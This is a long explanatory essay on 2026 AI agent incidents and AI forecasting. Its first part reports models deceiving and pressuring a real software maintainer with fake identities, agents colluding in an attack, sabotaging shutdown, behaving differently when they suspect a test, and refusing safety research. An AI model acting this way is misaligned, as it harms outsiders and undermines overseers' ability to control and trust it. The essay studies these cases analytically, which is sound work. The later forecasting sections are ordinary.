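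A second case came to light the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst incident, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

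Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task, and said that this kind of deception had until recently been "largely theoretical". Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the model had no goals of its own and stayed focused on its assignment. This supports Omohundro's reasoning, which does not assume that an AI is hostile.

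The test conditions made misbehaviour more likely. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and mistakes in the set-up made some runs seem impossible to solve without cheating. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to complete the task.

### Resisting shutdown

The evidence on shutdown is more mixed. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the models had finished. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when told not to interfere. One model did so up to 97% of the time. The rates changed a lot with the wording of the instructions. Because shutdown would have interrupted the task, the models may have been trying to finish the work rather than to survive.

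The agents in the Hugging Face attack often acted against their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the others useful information, and several crashed or ended their own runs this way. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

Omohundro's argument can explain this too. If an agent's goal is for the group to succeed, sacrificing one run may serve that goal. But because the argument fits both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, we can't use it to predict either unless we know the agent's goal. In most thought experiments the author chooses that goal, whereas people have to infer a real system's goal from its behaviour.

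Other tests have not found the predicted behaviour. AISI saw no agent try to break out of its secure test environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, including when they faced replacement. According to Nexairi Mentis, a website that summarised the study, the researchers confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models, although two of them often refused to do the research.

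### Behaving differently under test

After the incident in Britain, AISI researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would do the same thing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
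| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models appear to behave far better than Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, and the later models did so much more often. In a related experiment, models that suspected such a test generally refrained from misbehaving. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

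This matches only part of what Bostrom predicted. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well now because it plans to behave badly later, and these experiments contain no evidence of such a plan. A model might also behave well because it has learned to give good answers to ethical questions and the situation resembles one. Either way, evaluators learn less from a good result if the model detected what they were looking for.

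Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that the real people it was attacking were simulated, and continued the attack. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project's maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning like this, and every instance they found favoured the conclusion that the target was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning", which is common in humans but wouldn't occur in an ideal optimiser.

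### Understanding without obeying

The prediction that AI would misread plain instructions appears to have been wrong. In all these cases the models generally understood what people wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Mythos 5 ruled out one method early in the British incident because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It later concluded that the consequences were real but continued anyway.

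Järviniemi and colleagues tested this gap between understanding and action by replaying the incident in a simulation. Just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, they added to its notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

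Anthropic's replays suggest that information is better at preventing an attack than at stopping one already in progress. Infobae reports that a warning in the notes before the attack began cut the share of runs in which the model started one from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model gave up in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

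In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker ridiculed the idea of a literal-minded machine, asking how an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet cause disaster through elementary misunderstandings. He was right that capable AI would understand ordinary requests, but people disagree about whether anyone serious had predicted otherwise.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making people happy that puts electrodes in their brains. He added that the AI might well know that its programmers had meant something else, but would pursue the goal they had written, so he was not predicting that it would misunderstand them. An example from Yudkowsky is easier to read as a prediction of misunderstanding. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), an AI that has learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people fills space with microscopic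 smiley faces.

In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky's circle had expected it to be very hard to put human values into a form a computer could use, but that GPT-4 could already judge everyday outcomes about as sensibly as most people. He did not accuse them of predicting that AI would fail to understand people. Yudkowsky and a colleague, Rob Bensinger, replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about such judgements.

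The 2026 incidents support that answer on one point, since Mythos 5 could describe the harm and still cause it. But Barnett's complaint is partly right, because if an AI can judge outcomes sensibly, developers can use its judgements to train and monitor other systems. People would not have expected this from the early stories. It is also too strong to say that a model "doesn't care" when it obeyed a direct instruction 22 times out of 25.

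### One AI or many

In a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against the early picture of a single dominant AI. Bostrom discussed both that picture and worlds with several powerful AIs. So far Hanson has been closer to the truth. Several companies sell advanced models in weaker and stronger versions, and new versions arrive every few months.

The Hugging Face attack gives reason to doubt that many AIs would keep one another in check, because over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack joined in. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, so they were hardly independent. Redwood Research suggests that training agents to work together may have taught them to go along with their peers, and quotes one agent that noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but "peers doing it".

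The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a reason not to generalise from that 90%. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure mostly describes agents that were already doing so.

### Hits, misses and the number of attempts

People remember successful predictions more easily than failed ones. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. No one keeps a comparable list of cases in which an agent met an obstacle and stopped.

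After incidents of its own, Anthropic searched past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it found. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This suggests that serious incidents of this type are rare, but the search was not designed to find cheating that didn't involve the internet, and Claude could have missed some incidents.

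Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, so they weren't rare in AISI's exercise. They can still be rare across all use, since very few people ask an AI to break into a network with its safeguards off.

The old predictions also gave little warning of when or how such behaviour would appear. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had written about the risks of AI for years, but she said on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack surprised her.

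### Contrived tests and borrowed stories

Researchers may also see what they expect to see. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and readily saw human traits in their animals. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had raised to use signs, he found that Nim was often copying signs a teacher had just made. Summerfield and colleagues think AI research needs better controls and clearer theories to avoid the same mistake.

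Some of the newer work meets that standard better. Vaid announced the experiments in advance and changed one detail at a time, such as whether the record marked a cheat as accepted. Nobody scripted the incidents in which agents attacked Hugging Face or tricked a programmer, so a leading scenario can't explain them, although the impossible tasks clearly encouraged that behaviour.

The criticism still applies to how researchers interpret the records. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Their counts of messages are therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' motives.

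Finally, models learn from text that includes decades of stories about dangerous AI, so they may be imitating the AI in those stories. Some evidence for this comes from an Anthropic paper quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which found signs that earlier safety research in the training data had influenced a model's behaviour. The Anthropic paper also found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable made it less likely to misbehave in other ways. The researchers think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being bad in general.

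If models are imitating stories about AI, some of these correct predictions are partly self-fulfilling, and they are weaker evidence that any capable mind would behave this way. The behaviour is still just as dangerous, since the maintainer in the British incident faced the same malicious code whether the model worked out the plan itself or picked it up from a novel. Imitation also explains an AI fighting to stay switched on better than it explains one cheating on a programming test because a colleague did, since many stories feature the first and few feature the second.

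### From these systems to far more capable ones

These cases refute two claims about superintelligence: that an AI that understands what people want will necessarily do it, and that an AI will deceive people only if someone tells it to.

These results don't show that misbehaviour grows with capability. In the AISI tests, the attack rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three successive OpenAI models, but the 32% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra's output described what it was shown as fake in 89% of runs. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in later models. How a company trains a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable the model is.

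Stronger systems may behave worse if their training doesn't improve. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical barrier, such as being unable to open an account. For the other five models, the reason was mostly harm or the limits of the task. Greater ability removes practical barriers, so GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than the same score from Opus 5.5.

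The largest gap is between these incidents and the permanent loss of control that people fear. The agents of 2026 sought passwords, accounts and other people's computers to finish a task. This is some evidence that AI agents will seek power, but it is not evidence for the stronger claim, which Thorstad treated separately, that they will seek enough power to disempower humanity. None of the agents showed a lasting goal like the paperclip maximiser's, which would give an AI a reason to keep acquiring power after finishing its task.

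## Forecasting AI from scenarios and from measured trends

How much the incidents of 2026 should worry anyone depends partly on how capable AI will be in a few years. Forecasters have two main ways to estimate this. They can extend the trend in a measurement that has risen steadily, or write a scenario, a detailed story of one possible future in which each event leads to the next.

Extending a measured trend predicts only a number for a given date. It doesn't cover other questions, such as who will control the AI and whether voters will put up with it. A scenario covers those questions, but its author has to guess the answers to most of them, and readers rarely learn how confident the author is in each guess. People who write AI scenarios usually rely on trends for the first year or two and on judgement after that.

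### METR's measure of task length

Forecasters rely most on the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this length is measured. METR collected over a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and paid skilled professionals to do most of them while it timed their work. To test an AI agent, METR has it attempt each task six times, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

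A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work. It doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
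| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because it is running out of tasks that the strongest models fail. Even for Opus 4.6, METR's error range ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress at recent rates. METR's time-horizon chart, the best known in AI forecasting, therefore can no longer place the strongest models precisely.

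METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023 (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new figures, estimates that the horizon has recently grown tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months, and predicts that growth will slow again.

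### From a curve to a date

Suppose AI can do 8-hour tasks, and someone wants to know when it will manage 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. Those tasks are 21 times as long, which is about 4.4 doublings. Getting there would take 31 months if task length doubles every seven months, or 18 months if it doubles every four. METR has published doubling times close to both, so the choice between them could by itself put a forecast off by more than a year.

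The 167-hour mark is also an arbitrary point on the curve. If the trend continues, it will pass a month, a year and a century of human work, but no value counts as "superintelligence" unless someone has chosen a threshold. Operational definitions had the same problem, and extrapolating the trend doesn't solve it. Even an AI that could finish century-long programming projects might still perform poorly in other fields, such as medicine.

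METR gives three reasons why even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do most jobs. The people it timed were like new hires, who work more slowly than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are nearly all about software. They are also unusually tidy, with results that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no clear moment of success. According to one of METR's *Notes*, even when AI agents' code changes passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, the people who run the software projects would have turned down about half of them.

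Figures from inside AI companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is fast improvement, but on much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. A common way of extending METR's chart gives nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

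A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI performance on real work followed the same curve as the benchmark, it would lag by 20 months at four months per doubling, which hardly matters to someone worried about the 2030s. The essay argues that performance on real work is also improving more slowly, so the gap is widening. A widening gap would matter a great deal, but the evidence for it is less than a year of data from one company.

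### AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Scott Alexander. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research, and each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. The story has two endings, depending on how a small oversight committee votes. Everyone dies in the ending where the company keeps going at full speed, while in the one where it slows down, people go on to settle the solar system.

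Kokotajlo has said that the aim was to show people where AI is heading by default, so that later policy proposals would make more sense. He and his co-authors say the story is a forecast, not a recommendation.

The scenario is based on a quantitative model, whose early version had two stages. The first extended METR's curve until AI could replace programmers, and the second estimated how much faster research would go once AI was doing it. The first stage allowed for the horizon to double at a steady rate or for each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before.

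The blogger titotal, a physicist, published a long criticism of the model in June 2025 that focused on that second curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months whether AI starts with hour-long tasks or one-second tasks, so the present abilities of AI hardly affect the date.

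The two curves are difficult to tell apart over short periods. Going from 8 hours to 167 takes 17.5 months with steady doubling and just under 15 with shrinking doublings, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After 40 months, steady doubling has reached about four years of full-time work, while the other curve has reached infinity. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also sees no sign of the trend levelling off, though it notes that the start of an S-shaped curve looks just like steady doubling.

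The choice of threshold is as shaky as the choice of curve. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo had thought this would take a horizon of three years at 80% reliability. He cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him, though no measurement required the change. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called it a huge weakness that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They have since tried other measures, including AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

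### The odds of a whole story

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, even though details make it more vivid and easier to believe. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%.

Defenders reply that nobody expects the exact story to come true, and that one story stands for many similar ones. If AI gets out of control through a stolen password in one version and a bribed official in another, both count toward the chance of that outcome. If ten stories each had a 6% chance and no two could both happen, together they would give their shared ending a 60% chance.

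This is a fair reply if the author says beforehand which features the similar stories have in common. Otherwise almost any outcome can count as a near miss. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation about *AI 2027*, the interviewer suspects that if an event due in November 2025 failed to happen, people would say that the general trend still held. Her guest Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, complains that *AI 2027* draws one line on a chart and then says the error bars are very large. She asks why it draws that line if the error bars fill the chart.

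The date in *AI 2027* was a forecast of the single most likely year, which can still be less than 50% likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, Alexander puts a 50% chance on AGI by 2034, but the story he finds most likely has it arriving in 2031. Given the title *AI 2027*, many readers will have missed this distinction.

### Revisions, and how events have compared

The forecasters have changed their dates several times, both earlier and later. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"), the editor 一色 reported the model's forecast from December 2025 and attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

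| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, in the model | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence, in the model | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's own estimate | Mid-2028 (earlier, late 2029) |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | 2027 |

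The latest change is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of that speedup below 4%.

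A forecast that moves by years within a few months was never very precise, although the forecasters were right to revise it when evidence arrived, and they published their model's failure along with the new dates. Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several methods, which mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods are less independent than they look, since several start from the same recent figures about Anthropic.

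Those figures may have another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of notes begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later. If so, AI research done by AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thought, and there is less reason to expect further acceleration.

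How accurate *AI 2027* has been so far depends on the measure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues think AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the scenario's figure for the length of real tasks AI can finish was more than a hundred times too high, though it adds that the authors had warned of a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

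This is a good record for such a specific story. However, all these comparisons concern the early part, which could be based on existing trends. The later part depends on the goals of very capable AI and on how a committee would vote, and a correct revenue forecast is not evidence about either.

### Older forecasts

Kokotajlo had tried this before, in his 2021 *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about language models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that those about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. For example, he had expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to reshape public debate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society, because those effects depend on how millions of people react.

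A more elaborate forecast was too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out the method:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Allow for better algorithms, which reduce the amount needed each year.
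4. Work out when somebody will be able to afford the rest.

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander judges that its premises were impressively correct but its conclusion was about twenty years too late. He mainly blames Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. She took it from the only study available and rounded it down because she was unsure.

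Changing one such number can move a forecast by more than a decade. Suppose, with invented figures rather than Cotra's, that AI needs ten billion times more effective computing than it has, and that hardware and spending together double the supply each year. If better algorithms multiply the supply by another 1.3 a year, the wait is 24 years. If they multiply it by 3, the wait is 13. In a comment on the essay, an Astral Codex Ten reader suggested that social pressure had fixed a respectable-sounding date, and that other inputs would have been changed to preserve it. Alexander doubts this because he thinks Cotra had little choice over the number that mattered most. The reader answered that Cotra later shortened the forecast by changing several other inputs, so there had been plenty of room for choice. Neither can prove the point, which is a good reason to publish every input.

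Groups of forecasters have done no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and then spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

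The experts were less wrong about the Olympiad, but this is weak evidence about who is right on extinction. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

AI researchers' forecasts were even less accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one such problem, found by its AI agents, in September 2026, about 28 years sooner. Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on a very hard set of mathematics questions by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He says he had assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began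 in 2024, but the faster trend continued.

By his account, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a technology and its effects better than they fit a general rule that everyone underestimates AI.

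### A trend that bent

Many expert forecasts of AI progress have been too slow, but extrapolating from trends can also fail because trends change. One example is the trend in perplexity, a text-prediction score that OpenAI measures after the first stage of training. OpenAI reports its logarithm, called "loss", and a lower figure is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models.

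Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected a year to bring the improvement that in fact took about seven weeks.

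Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure why the trend line bends. AI may have begun to speed up the company's research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models and then released two years of delayed improvements at once. If so, the fast pace will end when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. These explanations fit the past equally well but imply quite different futures, so the trend alone can't show which is right.

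The old loss curve was also a poor guide to what models could do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, but in the nearly three years between them METR's time horizon rose about ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to almost 6 hours. The improvement came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about loss and publishes Anthropic's own curve. OpenAI adds that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so this curve doesn't show where superintelligence would appear either.

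Whether AI progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures and none on a fourth. The fourth gives models only five attempts to write working code, with no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for those conditions.

### How far apart current forecasts are

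Most estimates of when AGI will arrive now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). These three forecasts all date from 2026:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| A simple model by Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
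| Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% chance by 2034 |

The milestones don't explain the order of these dates, because Lifland and colleagues give the earliest date for the hardest milestone, AI that does all white-collar work. A single profession that is hard to automate could delay it. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Lifland and colleagues wrote just after METR's report on Anthropic, whereas Kwa wrote nine months before it. Alexander's own range is also wide, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, partly because he doesn't know how much AI will speed up its own development and doubts that anyone else does.

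Only Alexander goes on to define superintelligence, and he gives two definitions. The first is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different systems may excel in different fields. He gives even odds that this will come within four years of AGI. The second is AI that, with its own laboratories and factories, could produce a century of technological progress in a year. He gives even odds that this will come within ten years. Much of the second definition concerns power, because factories take time to build no matter how intelligent the AI is. His forecast date therefore depends on which definition he uses, even though his view of AI stays the same.

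### Objections to writing scenarios at all

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write a scenario of their own. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They think such forecasting makes sense only for people who already believe that AI's abilities will drive events. If people and institutions decide how a technology spreads, they argue, the future is too open for a single story to capture. They would rather measure the present, since the two camps disagree even about basic facts such as how fast people are adopting AI.

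They are right that a story about AI's abilities can leave out most of what decides its effects. But "much like 2025" is also a forecast that events can prove wrong. People who must decide now whether to build power stations, or whether to retrain as programmers, need some view of the next ten years. Several contrasting scenarios could help them without committing anyone to one worldview.

Huang mainly objects that AI forecasts can change what they describe, whereas a prediction about who will become pope has no effect on the cardinals. A prominent forecast can convince investors, companies and governments that an AI race is inevitable, which leads them to join it. It can also discourage people who might have prevented the outcome, as happened to a friend of Huang's who works in AI safety.

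There is some evidence for this, and it applies to measured trends as much as to scenarios. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the best score on METR's chart, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to keep the curve rising. The money helps the trend continue, but it also gives companies a reason to train their models on tasks like METR's. If they do, the chart would keep rising but be a weaker guide to how well the models do other work.

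According to Reboot, Kokotajlo told Huang that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that the scenario would have that much influence. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people settling matters in private. Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his own influence, and wishes the policy proposals had appeared with the story. The group has since published a plan, *AI 2040*, and its forecast of November 2026 applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. That condition partly answers the objection, because it makes clear that the outcome depends on a choice. But if governments do slow AI down, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

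Some forecasters also offer to bet. The *AI 2027* website invited critics to bet against its authors and promised payment to anyone who found errors. A bet forces both sides to agree on what would count as losing, which most arguments about superintelligence don't do. But bets can take years to settle. In 2010, Lee and a friend made a bet about self-driving cars that came due only in 2026, when Lee won.

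Bets about catastrophe have a further difficulty, because someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect if it happens. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan, who doubted that AI would wipe out humanity, pay $100 immediately. If people are still here on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

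## How to tell whether an argument about future AI is grounded

Someone who has to decide now what to believe about superintelligence can't wait for a bet to resolve in 2030, and can only judge whether the argument behind a forecast is grounded. In a grounded argument, the author states the premises, marks each one as observed, extrapolated or assumed, and says what would show the conclusion to be wrong. Forecasters and philosophers of science have both proposed ways to check whether an argument does this.

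### Judging a prediction before its date

One shortcut would be to find out which forecasters deserve trust. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years from when they were written, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed.

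Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The column used instead recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, so I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each counted as an expert in one row and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by people working on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The samples are small, and the difference doesn't show which group to believe. People who work on AGI may be optimistic because they know more, or optimists may choose that work.

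In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concentrate on the argument for a prediction instead of the person making it. They point out that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and that people who predict AI get almost none.

Armstrong and colleagues start by looking for the part of a claim that could turn out false. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem sets no limit on what a machine can do, although it seems to rule out thinking machines. The most they can derive from it is a prediction that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. Bruce Edmonds's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem rules out just as little, because it is compatible with a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

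They also look for premises that the author never wrote down. If a prediction extends a historical pattern, they suggest asking whether the pattern would have survived had history gone a little differently. Robin Hanson, for example, predicted the date and speed of an AI revolution from the spacing of earlier revolutions such as farming and industry. That spacing looks partly accidental, because industry might have come much later if Europe had had less coal. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does better, because it is hard to think of a small change to the last fifty years that would have broken it. METR's trend in task length probably falls in between. It has lasted only since 2019 and depends on a few companies' willingness to spend enormous sums.

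A study of Kurzweil's predictions shows why someone other than the forecaster should mark them. Nine volunteers marked the predictions for 2009 in a book he published in 1999, allowing two extra years. They judged "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their verdicts, which is good for predictions made a decade ahead. In an assessment Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 127 out of 147, or 86%.

### When speculation is legitimate

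The philosopher Peter Achinstein, in *Scientific Speculation* (2019), describes speculating as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them. Most claims about what a superintelligence would do are speculation in this sense. Achinstein thinks scientists are allowed to speculate, so calling these claims speculation isn't necessarily a criticism.

Schindler, in *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book on the subject, lists three simpler rules that Achinstein rejects. Newton declared that he made no hypotheses, though he made many. Karl Popper allowed speculation as long as the speculator tests it, which leaves open how soon. Paul Feyerabend would have let scientists speculate as wildly as they liked. A review in Metapsychology illustrates the trouble with requiring early tests with the example of atomic theory, which took many centuries to produce any results that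 people could check. It adds that Feyerabend's rule doesn't account for the ways speculation can hold science back, though Feyerabend would have agreed that scientists can speculate irresponsibly.

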